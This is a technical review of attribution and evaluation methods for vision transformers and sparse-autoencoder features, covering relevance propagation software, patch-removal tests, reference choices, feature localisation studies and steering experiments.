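Achtibat and colleagues released the LXT library, which is documented in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*. LXT handles language models and vision transformers, and includes a slower version that applies each rule explicitly. According to the licence, LRP is patented and free to use only for personal and scientific purposes. In early 2025, Arras and colleagues found that their modified-gradient software computed AttnLRP 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT on a BERT model and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

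Most LRP software attaches its rules to whole modules, such as an attention block, so each new design needs new code. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, criticise LXT for needing a modified copy of every model it supports. Zennit, a more general library, also requires users to adapt its rules to unfamiliar designs. Lee and Millan Arias instead propose DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to basic operations such as additions and matrix products. Deep learning software already records these operations as a graph to compute gradients, so DynamicLRP can follow that graph through any model whose operations it supports.

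The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of a + b is 1 for both terms, so the software doesn't keep a or b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP handles this with what Lee and Millan Arias call promises. When it reaches such an addition, it sets the relevance aside and continues backward until it finds stored values. It reruns the operations from there to recover a and b, divides the relevance, and passes the shares along the path it has already followed. Residual connections can leave two branches waiting for each other, so the algorithm puts blocked operations in a queue.

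DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92% of 31,465 graph nodes in 15 architectures, including models for speech and for reading charts. A node counts as covered if a rule exists for its operation, so the figure doesn't measure how accurate the attributions are. On tests that remove parts of the image in order of relevance, DynamicLRP did about as well as specialised software on a vision transformer and slightly better on VGG16 (1.77 against 1.69).

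Its proposed rule for additions also deserves some caution. It divides relevance by the absolute size of the terms:

R_a = R × |a| / (|a| + |b|)

For the earlier terms of 3 and −1, this gives 1.5 and 0.5, so it prevents explosions but again credits the term that lowered the sum. A transformer has two residual additions per layer, so these sign errors could accumulate. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) also assigns rules to basic operations, using just four types, to cover designs such as Swin and PVT, for which AttnLRP lacks some rules.

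## Removing patches, as an explanation method and as a test

Gradient and relevance methods calculate a patch's contribution from how the network processed the original image. A more direct approach is to remove the patch and run the network again. The patch counts as evidence for a class or feature if removing it changes the score for that class or feature. This approach comes closest to what Sarpong and Commey mean by a causal effect, because it intervenes on the input.

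Researchers remove patches both to make attribution maps and to test maps made by other methods. Either way, they have to decide what to put in a patch's place, because every pixel in an image must have a value.

### Hiding one patch at a time

The simplest removal method is occlusion, also called leave-one-out. It replaces one patch with part of a reference image, such as plain black, and scores the patch by how far the target falls:

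score of patch i = f(image) − f(image with patch i replaced)

Occlusion misses evidence that the image contains twice. If a picture shows two dogs and either is enough for the class "dog", hiding one barely changes the model's output, so both dogs score about zero. Finding such evidence requires hiding patches in combination.

### Hiding patches in combination

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide random parts of the image thousands of times. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid whose cells are on or off with equal probability. The method enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, which avoids sharp edges, shifts it by a random amount, and dims the pixels under the "off" cells to zero. A pixel's score is the average target over the masks that left it visible:

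RISE score of pixel i = average of f(masked image), given that i is visible

For a photograph of several sheep that a ResNet50 partly labelled "cow", the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

In the three-patch example, A, B and C hold 2, 1 and 0, and the target at C is 1.43. Hiding whole patches this way gives them RISE scores of 1.38, 0.96 and 0.82. The order is right, but C scores 0.82 even though replacing it with zero has no effect. This happens because the target is usually positive whether or not C is visible, so only the differences between RISE scores are meaningful.

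Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding a patch to every possible set of other patches. With d patches, the value of patch i is

φ_i = average over k = 0 to d − 1 of [ average over sets S of k other patches of ( f(S and i) − f(S) ) ]

Here f(S) is the target when only the patches in S are visible. The values add up to the target for the full image minus the target with every patch hidden. Patches with equal effects get equal values, and a patch that never changes the target gets zero.

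With a reference of zero, adding A raises the target by 1.33 if A comes first and by 0.93 if B is already there, averaging 1.13. Adding B raises it by 0.50 if B comes first and by 0.10 if A is already there, averaging 0.30. C gets 0. These scores add up to 1.43 and almost match the 1.14, 0.29 and 0 that integrated gradients assigned.

An image with 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ sets of visible patches, too many to compute exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP approximates them by running the network on a random sample of sets. It then fits one score per patch with a weighted regression, so that the scores of the visible patches in each set add up to roughly the network's prediction for that set.

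In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) train a second network, ViT-Shapley, to output all the scores at once. They first fine-tune a copy of the classifier with random patches hidden, so that its predictions stay close to the original's predictions on the full image. They then train ViT-Shapley using the same kind of fit that KernelSHAP makes for a single image, which doesn't need correct Shapley values as training targets. ViT-Shapley's scores for the true class had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with fully converged KernelSHAP scores.

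One weakness is that the map explains the fine-tuned copy rather than the original model. The copy learns to predict what the original would output on average given the visible patches, so a patch that the original ignores can still get credit if it helps predict the content of a patch that the original uses.

### What removal costs

| Method | Forward passes for one image |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | 197 |
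| Occlusion, sliding a 64-pixel square in steps of 8 | about 440 |
| RISE | 2,000 to 8,000 |
| KernelSHAP, to match ViT-Shapley's accuracy | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| ViT-Shapley | 1, after 19 to 60 hours of training |

The lower figure for KernelSHAP uses paired sampling, which runs each random set together with its complement.

Relevance propagation takes far less computation than occlusion for one target, but it needs a new backward pass for each further target, while each forward pass in occlusion gives the values of all targets. Covert and colleagues timed an early LRP method at 0.16 seconds and occlusion at 0.82 seconds on X-rays with one score to explain. With 37 pet breeds to explain, LRP took 5.6 seconds and occlusion took 0.9.

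For SAE features, 197 forward passes give the effect of each patch on every feature at every token. Occlusion therefore takes less compute than relevance propagation to map a few hundred features in the same image, but more to map a handful.

### Insertion and deletion

Nobody knows the correct map for a real network, so researchers usually grade maps by removal too. The deletion test removes patches in order of their scores, highest first, and records the target after each step. If the model used the highest-scoring patches, the target should fall quickly. The insertion test adds the patches to a reference image in the same order, and the target should then rise quickly. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes the deletion procedure under an older name, pixel-flipping.

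Each test summarises its curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average target over all steps. If the map ranks the patches u₁, u₂, …, u_d, then

deletion area = average over k of f(image with u₁ … u_k replaced)

insertion area = average over k of f(reference with u₁ … u_k restored)

A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. In the example with a reference of zero, a map that ranks the patches A, B, C gives deletion values of 1.43, 0.50, 0 and 0, which average 0.48. The plain gradient ranks them C, A, B, which gives 1.43, 1.43, 0.50 and 0, an average of 0.84. The insertion areas are 1.05 for A, B, C and 0.69 for C, A, B, so the gradient scores worse on both tests because it puts the empty patch first.

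The tests use only the order in which a method ranks the patches. Gradient×input scored the patches 1.60, 0.20 and 0, and the value-path rule scored them 1.14, 0.29 and 0. The two methods differ on how much more A matters than B, but they get identical results because they rank the patches in the same order.

The tests can also produce scores so close together that maps are hard to tell apart. On ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, Covert and colleagues found that the insertion area was 0.951 for a random patch order and 0.985 for the best map, since the model recognised the large objects from almost any subset of patches.

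Removal-based methods have an advantage in these tests because both the methods and the tests measure the effect of removal. The advantage was especially large for ViT-Shapley, which Covert and colleagues evaluated with the same fine-tuned classifier it had been trained to explain. Faithfulness correlation, which Šula used, also compares scores with the effect of removal. Agreement among these tests is therefore weaker evidence than the number of tests suggests.

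### What "removed" means

In the example, the effect of removing a patch depends on how it is removed. The table shows how far the target falls when each patch is set to 0, set to 1, or left unchanged but blocked so that no token can attend to it. A negative number means the target rises.

| Patch | Set to 0 | Set to 1 | Hidden from attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | −0.17 |
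| C | 0 | −1.07 | −0.24 |

B supports the feature in the first column, is irrelevant to it in the second and opposes it in the third. Setting B to 0 leaves its token with a sixth of the attention, but the token contributes nothing. Removing the token raises A's attention weight from 4/7 to 4/5 and the target from 1.43 to 1.60.

These answers are all valid because they correspond to different questions, such as what would happen if B were blank and what would happen if the network never received B.

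Shapley values are steadier in this case. Hiding patches from attention gives Shapley values of 1.18 for A and 0.25 for B, because half of B's value comes from the case where A is hidden too and B is the only source left.

The choice of how to remove an input can also change which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove this for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. For example, in the model 3x₁ + 2x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, setting an input to zero lowers the output by 3 for x₁ and by 8 for x₂, so the deletion test favours gradient×input, which ranks x₂ first. If the test instead adds random noise that lowers an input by ½ on average, the output falls by an average of 1.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the test favours the plain gradient, which ranks x₁ first.

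Picard and colleagues' own version uses noise between 0 and 1, which raises the inputs on average. The smallest gradient should therefore go first, so their proof that the plain gradient is optimal has the order backwards. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the best order still depends on the gradient alone under noise, but not under zeros.

### How much the reference matters in practice

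Picard and colleagues graded 6,000 explanations of a vision transformer using nine references, the values that replace the removed parts of an image. The references came from a list that includes black, the average colour of the dataset, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of attribution methods under the deletion test changed so much between references that they consider it unreliable. The insertion ranking was somewhat more stable, but less stable than for a ResNet50. A researcher could therefore favour a method, deliberately or not, by choosing the reference.

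One reason is that a network can assign a high probability to a class even when the image is plain. When Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet50 only the reference images, it did so for several of them.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in partly hidden images. When they blacked out random patches, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", which look like the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had little to do with the part still visible.

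Removing patches can lower the target score because evidence is gone or because the altered image looks unnatural. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same criticism of pixel-flipping and argues that both effects contribute to the drop.

This affects insertion more than deletion because insertion starts from the reference. Picard and colleagues found that, for a ResNet50, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, while 80% of the deletion score came from images closer to it. A stable insertion ranking may therefore only reflect which maps most quickly produce images that resemble the training data.

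*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also prefers deletion for this reason, and reports that spread-out maps tend to score better on insertion and sharp maps on deletion. A method's score therefore depends partly on how blurry its maps are.

### Comparing groups of pixels separately

Both tests remove patches cumulatively, so they measure the effect of a low-ranked patch only after everything above it has gone. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, introduced SaCo, the measure that Šula used, to avoid this. It sorts the pixels by score into ten equal groups and replaces one group at a time with the image's average colour, restoring the others. Let s_i be the total score of group i. For each pair with s_i larger than s_j, SaCo adds the difference if removing group i lowers the model's confidence at least as much as removing group j, and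 subtracts it otherwise:

SaCo = sum over pairs of ±(s_i − s_j) / sum over pairs of (s_i − s_j)

A confident mistake therefore costs more than a near tie.

If each patch in the example is a group and the reference is zero, the value-path scores have a SaCo of 1. The plain gradient scores of 0.80, 0.20 and 1.00 have a SaCo of (0.60 − 0.20 − 0.80) / 1.60 = −0.25. Raw attention also has a SaCo of 1, even though it gives the empty patch a positive score, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change SaCo.

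Wu and colleagues applied SaCo and four common cumulative tests to ten methods on three vision transformers. On the cumulative tests, a map of random scores did about as well as several established methods and better than some. In one example, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were chosen by an explanation method or at random. Integrated gradients ranked best on three tests that remove the most important pixels first, and worst on the test that removes the least important first.

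Under SaCo, random maps scored close to zero and most methods scored higher, though none did very well. TransMM scored highest at 0.46, while the value-path form of LRP scored only 0.02. These scores used ten groups. TransMM scored 0.60 with five groups and 0.37 with twenty, so scores from studies with different numbers of groups are not comparable.

The criticism of cumulative tests seems stronger than the case for replacing them with SaCo. Random maps score zero under SaCo by design, since they are as likely to order a pair of groups correctly as incorrectly. This makes the scale easy to read but doesn't show that high-scoring methods are faithful. SaCo also still depends on a reference, here the average colour, and because it replaces one group at a time, it has the same problem with duplicated evidence as occlusion.

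### Getting the right output by another route

The network may recover the target during insertion without computing it the way it did for the original image. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To see how much rerouting can occur, they built a method that directly maximises the insertion score. It learns five nested masks, which keep between 10% and 90% of the image, by adjusting each to raise the class score, and then averages them into a map.

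On the vision transformer DeiT-S, these maps reached an insertion area of 0.844, compared with 0.596 for the best of five established methods. But when Zhang and McMillan ran the same procedure on a completely black image, it made the model predict the requested class for 99.5% of the classes they tried. The masks could only blend the black with one other uniform colour, so the evidence for the class must have come from the shape of the masks.

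They also looked at which channels the original prediction relied on in two convolutional networks. For each image, they switched off the most important channels one by one until the class probability had halved, then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The optimised maps kept 79% and 82% of their insertion scores, while the established methods in the main comparison kept between 36% and 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference for any method. The optimised maps therefore raised the class score mostly through other channels.

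The evidence for this second effect is weaker in the transformer. When Zhang and McMillan hid the patch tokens that the prediction relied on, the optimised maps kept 45% of their score, about the same as AttnLRP's 47%. The internal activations did move further from their original values than with other methods, but the black-image result is the clearest sign of a problem.

These experiments show that a high insertion score does not establish faithfulness. They don't show that gradient or relevance maps get their scores this way, since those methods never optimise the score. The risk is greater for methods that learn masks. It may also affect, to a lesser degree, methods that use such a test to choose their settings, as FocusViT does to choose its layers.

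Zhang and McMillan also found that the exploit can be avoided. When they blocked updates that would push internal activations away from their original values, the success rate on black images fell to 0.1%, and the insertion area was still 0.609.

### Better ways to remove a patch

Vision transformers, unlike convolutional networks, can process an image with a patch removed, without filling the gap with a reference colour. Attention works on any number of tokens, so one can leave out the patch's token or set the attention scores for it to a large negative number so that its weight becomes zero. The remaining tokens keep their position vectors.

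Jain and colleagues found that when they removed large parts of an image by dropping tokens, a small vision transformer's prediction often stayed the same, and when it changed, it tended to change to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows the same contrast with a ResNet-50.

This also made it easier to recognise a good map. Jain and colleagues tested maps from LIME, which, like KernelSHAP, fits scores to predictions on partly hidden images. In the ResNet, removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the prediction no faster than removing random ones. In the transformer, removing the patches ranked highest by the model's own LIME map changed the prediction clearly faster than removing random patches or those ranked highest by maps made for other networks.

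Jain and colleagues conclude that transformers don't need retraining to handle missing patches. Covert and colleagues disagree. In their experiments, most ways of hiding patches worked well until about a quarter of the image was hidden, but beyond that the probabilities of models without fine-tuning drifted away from the original ones. The two results are compatible, since a model's top class can stay the same while its probabilities change. The disagreement matters a lot for insertion, which begins with nearly everything hidden, but hardly at all for occlusion, which hides one patch. After fine-tuning, filling patches with zeros worked about as well as hiding their tokens, so training the model on incomplete images may matter more than how patches are removed.

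A further problem with dropping tokens is that one can't drop the token where an SAE feature fires, because the feature is measured there. For the "Despair" feature on the patch of floor, one could drop the tokens that cover the pills but would have to paint over the floor. The two effects would then measure different things, but one needs to compare them to find out whether the evidence lies where the feature fires.

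Another reply is to fill the removed area with something that looks natural. Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred copy of the image because a classifier might mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. They don't use blur in the deletion test, since a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that filling each segment with its own average colour hides less information from the model than using one colour throughout, especially when the segments are small. Picard and colleagues found a trade-off across all the standard references (replacement values) they tested, with those that removed information better producing images that looked less like the training data.

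Inpainting, which uses the rest of the image to generate a plausible fill, has the same trade-off. Picard and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, the inpainting program fills the gap with more snow, and the score stays high even though the map was right to highlight it.

They instead propose generating a reference for each model by adjusting an image until the inputs to the model's last layer are close to zero. This gave a better balance between removing information and staying familiar than the standard references did. But an image that is neutral for the final classifier may not be neutral for a feature in the middle of the network, so SAE features would need their own references.

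The remaining suggestion is to combine several tests or references. Symmetric relevance gain, for example, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. Its inventors found that this made rankings more consistent, but Picard and colleagues tried it with ten references on a ResNet50 and found it as unstable as the separate tests. They suspect that the original study left out the references that remove the most information.

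Averaging over colours doesn't prevent rerouting either, since Zhang and McMillan drew a new random colour at every step when they optimised their maps for convolutional networks. An average can also hide disagreement between the kinds of removal. In the example, removing patch B in the three ways changes the target by 0.10, 0 and −0.17. The average of −0.03 makes B look irrelevant, but its effect depends on what replaces it.

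## Whether features respond to the patches where they fire

People who name a feature from its activation map assume that it responds to the content of the patches where it fires. One way to check is to put those patches on a blank image and see whether the feature fires again. Han and colleagues did this in 2025 to test their method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), which replaces the activation map with the feature's instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF). The same three researchers extended the work in the longer 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues.

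### The insertion test

Both papers use CLIP ViT-L/14. For each layer, the researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE on 500 million patches from ImageNet's training images. Matryoshka SAEs usually learn features in nested groups, so that a small group can roughly reconstruct a token and larger groups add detail.

They computed iERFs with AttnLRP, integrated gradients (IG), KernelSHAP and plain gradients, starting from the token where the feature fired most strongly. They then added the image's patches to a blank canvas in the order each iERF gave, and measured how quickly the activation returned. For comparison, they also added patches in the order of the activation map, from strongest to weakest.

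In the 2026 paper, AttnLRP restored the activation fastest, with IG close behind. iERFs generally did better than the activation map across layers, and were slightly better even for features that respond to the patches where they fire.

Part of this advantage comes from using activation maps as the baseline, since they weren't designed to rank all the patches of an image. An SAE feature is zero at most tokens, so if it fires on 5 of 256 patches, its activation map doesn't rank the other 251. An iERF ranks all 256. A harder test would compare the feature's iERF with that of a different feature at the same token, which would show whether the iERF is specific to the feature or just highlights the main object in the image.

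AttnLRP outperformed KernelSHAP, which is surprising because removal-based methods usually have an advantage in such tests. KernelSHAP may have had too few forward passes, making its scores too noisy to do well, but Han and colleagues don't report how many it was given. A general weakness of insertion is that the inserted patches may activate a feature through a different route than the full image does.

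### The missing deletion test

The abstract of the 2025 paper says that CaFE is better at finding patches that recover or suppress a feature, but the paper reports only insertion scores. Han and colleagues explain on their workshop poster that they left out deletion because removing the patches at the selected location immediately set the feature to zero, so every method got the same score.

That result suggests that the patch where a feature fires is often necessary for the activation, even when its content looks irrelevant. This may be because a token's query depends on its own content. Blanking the patch of floor where the "Despair" feature fires may stop that token from collecting information from the pills. The three-patch example left out this effect by keeping the query constant.

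So both maps could be accurate for the same image. The activation map would mark a patch that the feature needs, and the iERF would mark the patches that supply most of the content. A better deletion test would keep the patch where the feature fires and remove only the others.

### Features that fire away from their evidence

The published examples make a good case that activation maps can hide what a feature represents:

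- **"Despair"**, which fires on the floor, does so only when the spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, according to Han and colleagues.
- **"Three"**, in layer 22, fires on patches with no obvious connection to one another. Its iERFs highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third.
- **"Knight armour"**, in layer 20, fires in scenes with armoured knights, so it could represent the knights or their surroundings. The iERF is concentrated on the metal texture and structure of the armour.
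- **"Green image"** is a class-token feature, and its iERFs cover the green regions of each picture.

The last example is the least controversial use of iERFs, because class-token features have no activation map. The poster has other examples, including features for glowing beige, white-brown fur and low resolution. A map may help less with low resolution because that is a property of the whole image.

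The maps don't fully support the other labels. The iERFs for "Three" show which objects contributed, but the count comes from the person looking at them. A feature for "several similar things" might produce the same maps. Removing one of the three objects or adding a fourth could distinguish the two. Either change should sharply reduce the activation of a feature for exactly three, but affect a feature for several less.

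### How common they are

Han and colleagues also looked through the first 100 features in each layer and counted those whose strongest patches did not match their iERFs, which they call non-localized features. There were few before layer 9, all of them on the class token. The share then rose, peaking at about 14% in layer 22.

Activation maps therefore seem adequate for most features, even in the layer where they perform worst. The figure is close to the 15% of features that moved in Ro and colleagues' cropping test on CLIP L/14, but the similarity may be a coincidence because that test can miss non-localized features.

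The 14% is also a rough estimate. With 100 features, sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 22%. The poster describes the features as "first 100 random", so it is unclear how the researchers chose them. If they took the lowest-numbered features of a nested autoencoder, they probably got unusually broad ones. The total may also include class-token features, which have no location, so the share of patch features that fire in misleading places could be lower.

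The count also depends on the iERFs being correct, which is a more basic problem. If AttnLRP highlights the wrong patches, a feature will look non-localized even when it fires on the patches that contain its evidence. The researchers made these judgments themselves, on one model, and acknowledge that they are subjective. Independent raters could reduce the subjectivity, but the iERFs could only be checked by experimenting on the image.

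### "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) provides better evidence that the effect is real, using a different model and a method that uses neither gradients nor relevance. Fel, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 features on DINOv2. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features for classification fired almost everywhere except on the animal.

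Some features depend on an animal in the image even though they fire on patches outside it, which makes them look like "background" features in an activation map. When Fel and colleagues removed the animal, the activation disappeared. The animal was also consistently the most important region in their RISE maps, each made from 8,000 randomly masked images. They call these "Elsewhere" features because each seems to represent that the animal is in the picture but not at the token where the feature fires.

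This evidence is more direct than the iERFs because it comes from changing the image and measuring the feature. The masked images look unnatural, but that alone would not single out the animal, since random masks hide the background as readily as the animal. Fel and colleagues suggest that the arrangement is useful because their classifier averages all the patch tokens and adds the class token. Evidence stored in the background would then still reach the classifier if something covered part of the animal.

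The examples show that a misplaced activation can matter a lot for a prediction and that careful human annotation may not catch it, but they don't show how many of the 32,000 features behave this way. Kim and colleagues, who separately annotated 6,600 features, had a "background" category for features that cover everything except the main object. Some of those could be "Elsewhere" features, and only changing the object would reveal it.

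### What "causal" would require

The 2025 paper has "causal" in its title and describes the iERF as the patches that causally drive a feature. The 2026 paper uses the same method and acronym, now written CAFE, but expands the acronym as "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation". It calls insertion a proxy for whether the chosen patches are sufficient, and its conclusion says it offers plausible explanations "rather than claiming formal causal identification". It lists interventions as future work.

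The weaker wording fits the evidence better, though the original claim had some basis because insertion intervenes on the image. The curves show that, averaged over images and features, the highest-ranked patches are effective at restoring an activation. They don't show that those patches are necessary for the activation, or confirm any single map, such as the one for "Despair".

It is especially hard to establish from a map that "Despair" needs both pills and a frowning face. In an image containing both, a feature that fires only when they appear together could have a similar map to one that adds half its strength for each.

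| The image contains | Feature that needs both | Feature that adds them up |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Pills only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Face only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pills and face | 1 | 1 |

On the image with both the pills and the face, Shapley values give each of them 0.5 for both features. If the first feature is the product of two inputs, IG from a reference of zero and AttnLRP's rule for products also give 0.5 each. The two features' maps would be identical, but the features would behave differently on half of the possible images.

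The direct test is to make all four images, keeping the patch of floor unchanged, and measure the feature at that patch in each. The same design would work for the "roaring face" feature, which Han and colleagues say needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. The test takes only four forward passes per picture, but the edits have to be convincing.

### Changing the feature instead of the image

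Steering, another kind of intervention, changes a feature's strength inside the network, as Stevens and colleagues did with their "sand" feature. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 and InternVL3, which connect an image encoder to a language model. They gave the encoder a blank white image, added one SAE feature's decoder direction to every token in a layer, and asked the language model what was in the image.

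The descriptions depended on the feature, since random directions of the same length and directions taken from other features gave much worse ones. Ferrando and colleagues graded the descriptions by generating images from them. The table shows the probability that such an image activated the feature more than a random ImageNet test image did, so 0.5 is chance.

| What the language model received | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
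|---|---|---|
| Blank image with steering | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top images with activation heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top images with heatmaps and steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone produced worse descriptions than looking at top images, but combining the two produced the best ones. Steering could therefore help check the labels in the CaFE papers. If steering the "Three" feature made a model describe three of something when shown a blank image, the label would be more credible.

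But steering cannot show which patches activated a feature, because it skips that part of the computation. Even if steering the "Despair" feature made the model talk about despair, the pills might not be why the feature fired on the floor.

Ferrando and colleagues examined 300 features for which steering and top images gave descriptions of very different quality. They measured quality by how well the described region overlapped with the patches where the feature fired. Steering often produced accurate descriptions of backgrounds, such as a cluster of branches with berries, where the top images led to "bird perched on a branch". With heatmaps, 125 of the 300 descriptions for InternVL3 mentioned animals. When the researchers hid the patches where the feature did not fire, only 19 did.

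Ferrando and colleagues call this contextual bias, meaning that the language model wrongly names whatever else is often in the picture. They are probably right in many cases, but their measure assumes that a feature represents what is at the patches where it fires. An "Elsewhere" feature for birds would violate this assumption. It would fire on the branches because of the bird, so the label "bird" would get a poor overlap score even though the bird caused the feature to fire. An iERF could distinguish the two cases, and removing the bird from the picture would be a better test.

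Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, make the effect of steering visible by turning the altered tokens back into an image. If h is a patch's token, z the feature's strength there and w its decoder direction, they compute

h′ = h + (γ − 1) × z × w

With γ = 1 nothing changes, and larger values strengthen the feature. In one example, the top images suggested a feature for pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have been for the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening it turned the tail white, which favours pale feathers. In seven of eight settings, a language model was better at predicting which of two new photographs would activate a feature more when it was given such reconstructions along with the most and least activating images. The gains were small, for example from 73.0% to 74.8% for DINOv3 on bird photographs.

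These results give little evidence about non-localized features, because Gu and colleagues excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. The reconstructions are also imperfect. When the researchers steered a patch feature and measured it again in the new image, it had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

For class-token features, the figure was 87.0%. Gu and colleagues used gradients to find the patch tokens that influenced each of these features, then altered those tokens. This comes closer to testing an attribution map, but both steering methods they compared altered the same patches, so the experiment doesn't show that gradients chose better patches than another method would have. They also altered tokens near the end of the network, where a token may already contain information from elsewhere in the image.

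### Links between features in different layers

AttnLRP's lead in the insertion test may not extend to every internal target. When Kim and colleagues traced how concepts in one layer of a ResNet50 contribute to concepts in a later layer, a different method performed best.

They grouped the vectors into clusters, used the cluster centres as concepts instead of SAE features, and described each vector as a sparse combination of these concepts. In six of the eight layers they compared, the SAE's reconstruction error was larger than the error from replacing every vector with zeros. To relate concepts in two layers, they ran only the part of the network between those layers and scored how closely its output pointed in the direction of a concept in the later layer. An attribution method then divided this score among the concepts in the earlier layer.

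To compare methods, they removed the earlier concepts in order of importance, or added them back, on 100 ImageNet images. IG gave the sharpest fall when concepts were removed and the fastest rise when they were added, ahead of methods including gradient×input and an older form of LRP. The supporting concepts alone sometimes produced a stronger match than the full set, because the full set also contains concepts that work against the target.

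The comparison didn't include AttnLRP, and a ResNet has no attention layers to which its special rules could apply. The result therefore doesn't contradict the CLIP test, but it means we can't assume relevance propagation is best for other networks or targets. The test may also favor IG, because IG's path raises all the concepts from zero to their actual strengths, and the test switches concepts between the same two values.

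In their residual replacement study, Kim and colleagues, the annotation team, used gradients to estimate how strongly SAE features in one layer of a vision transformer affect features in the next, and selected the most important features in each layer. They then set the selected features in one layer to their median strengths and measured how far the strengths of the selected features in later layers fell. The table shows the average fall over 1,500 ImageNet images for different numbers of selected features.

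| How they selected features | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |
| Plain gradients | 48.6% | 43.4% | 43.0% |
| LibraGrad's corrected gradients | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |

This is good evidence that correcting the gradient helps find real links between features, since the experiment switched features off instead of relying on the scores. It did not include IG or AttnLRP, so it doesn't show which of them is better inside a transformer. The method also averages each feature over all the tokens in an image, so it could show that a pill feature contributes to "Despair", but not that the pills were in one part of the picture and the activation in another.

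## Whether relevance has to add up to the output

Much of the appeal of layer-wise relevance propagation comes from conservation, the property that the scores add up to the output being explained. Researchers disagree about how much conservation matters. This affects the choice between AttnLRP and the simpler value-path rule, because AttnLRP's softmax rule does not fully conserve relevance.

### What a correct total guarantees

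Ali and colleagues treat conservation as an axiom, under which every input receives a share of the predicted score. Nishankar and colleagues add that relevance scores then have the same units as the prediction, so a patch with a relevance of 2 accounts for a fifth of a class score of 10. In a map that only ranks patches, a score of 2 gives only the patch's place in the order.

However, a correct total is easy to achieve. In the three-patch example, where A, B and C hold 2, 1 and 0 and the target at C is 1.43, a map has the right total if it gives every patch 0.48, or if it gives all 1.43 to the empty patch C. Rescaling can also correct almost any total. AttnLRP's scores of 0.80, 0.10 and 0 add up to 0.90, and multiplying them by 1.59 gives a total of 1.43 without changing the ranking.

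Requiring relevance to be conserved at each step is stricter than requiring only the finished map to add up to the output, and it can change how patches rank. Rescaling the finished map can't restore credit that a patch lost because its information moved through attention blocks.

Experiments by Ali and colleagues support this distinction, showing that a map can rank the inputs well even when its total is badly wrong. The researchers added words to an empty sentence in order of relevance and averaged a sentiment classifier's probability for the correct answer. Gradient×input scored 0.847. Holding the attention weights constant raised this to 0.855, holding LayerNorm's divisor constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both gave 0.908. On digit images, gradient×input's ranking scored 0.942, close to the corrected version's 0.948, even though its totals were almost anticorrelated with the model's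 output.

Mehri and colleagues found a similar pattern in EVA2-S, a vision transformer, when they switched off parts of LibraGrad, their method for correcting the gradient. The scores measure how far accuracy fell when they removed the highest-ranked patches first, so a higher score is better.

| Version of FullGrad+ | Deletion score |
|---|---|
| All repairs | 71.7 |
| All repairs, constant terms left out | 71.5 |
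| Attention not repaired | 65.2 |
| LayerNorm not repaired | 49.9 |
| Neither attention nor LayerNorm repaired | 61.2 |
| No repairs | 48.0 |

Relevance adds up exactly to the output only if the method also scores the layers' constant terms, but leaving them out made almost no difference. Restoring conservation in LayerNorm made a large difference. Restoring it only in attention gave worse results than restoring it in neither, so fixing conservation in one place can make a map worse if it still fails elsewhere.

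### Comparing totals with rankings

Mehri and colleagues also measured completeness error, the absolute difference between the class score and the sum of a map's scores. The table gives averages over seven vision transformers. On the deletion test, a random order scored 25.4.

| Method | Completeness error | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 6.2 | 32.1 |
| Gradient×input | 8.3 | 30.7 |
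| AttnLRP | 13.6 | 44.9 |
| Value-path rule | 216.1 | 39.8 |

The two methods with the smallest errors ranked patches worst. Gradient×input's error is probably small only because its scores nearly cancel, which leaves an error about as large as the class score. TransMM, which weights attention by its gradient and isn't designed to match the class score, got 48.7 on the six models it works with.

The value-path rule's average error comes mostly from EVA2-S, where its error was 1,233. On the large standard vision transformer, its total was still further from the correct one than AttnLRP's, with an error of 29.5 compared with 11.0. Constant terms are one likely reason, since the version of LibraGrad that scores them had an error of zero.

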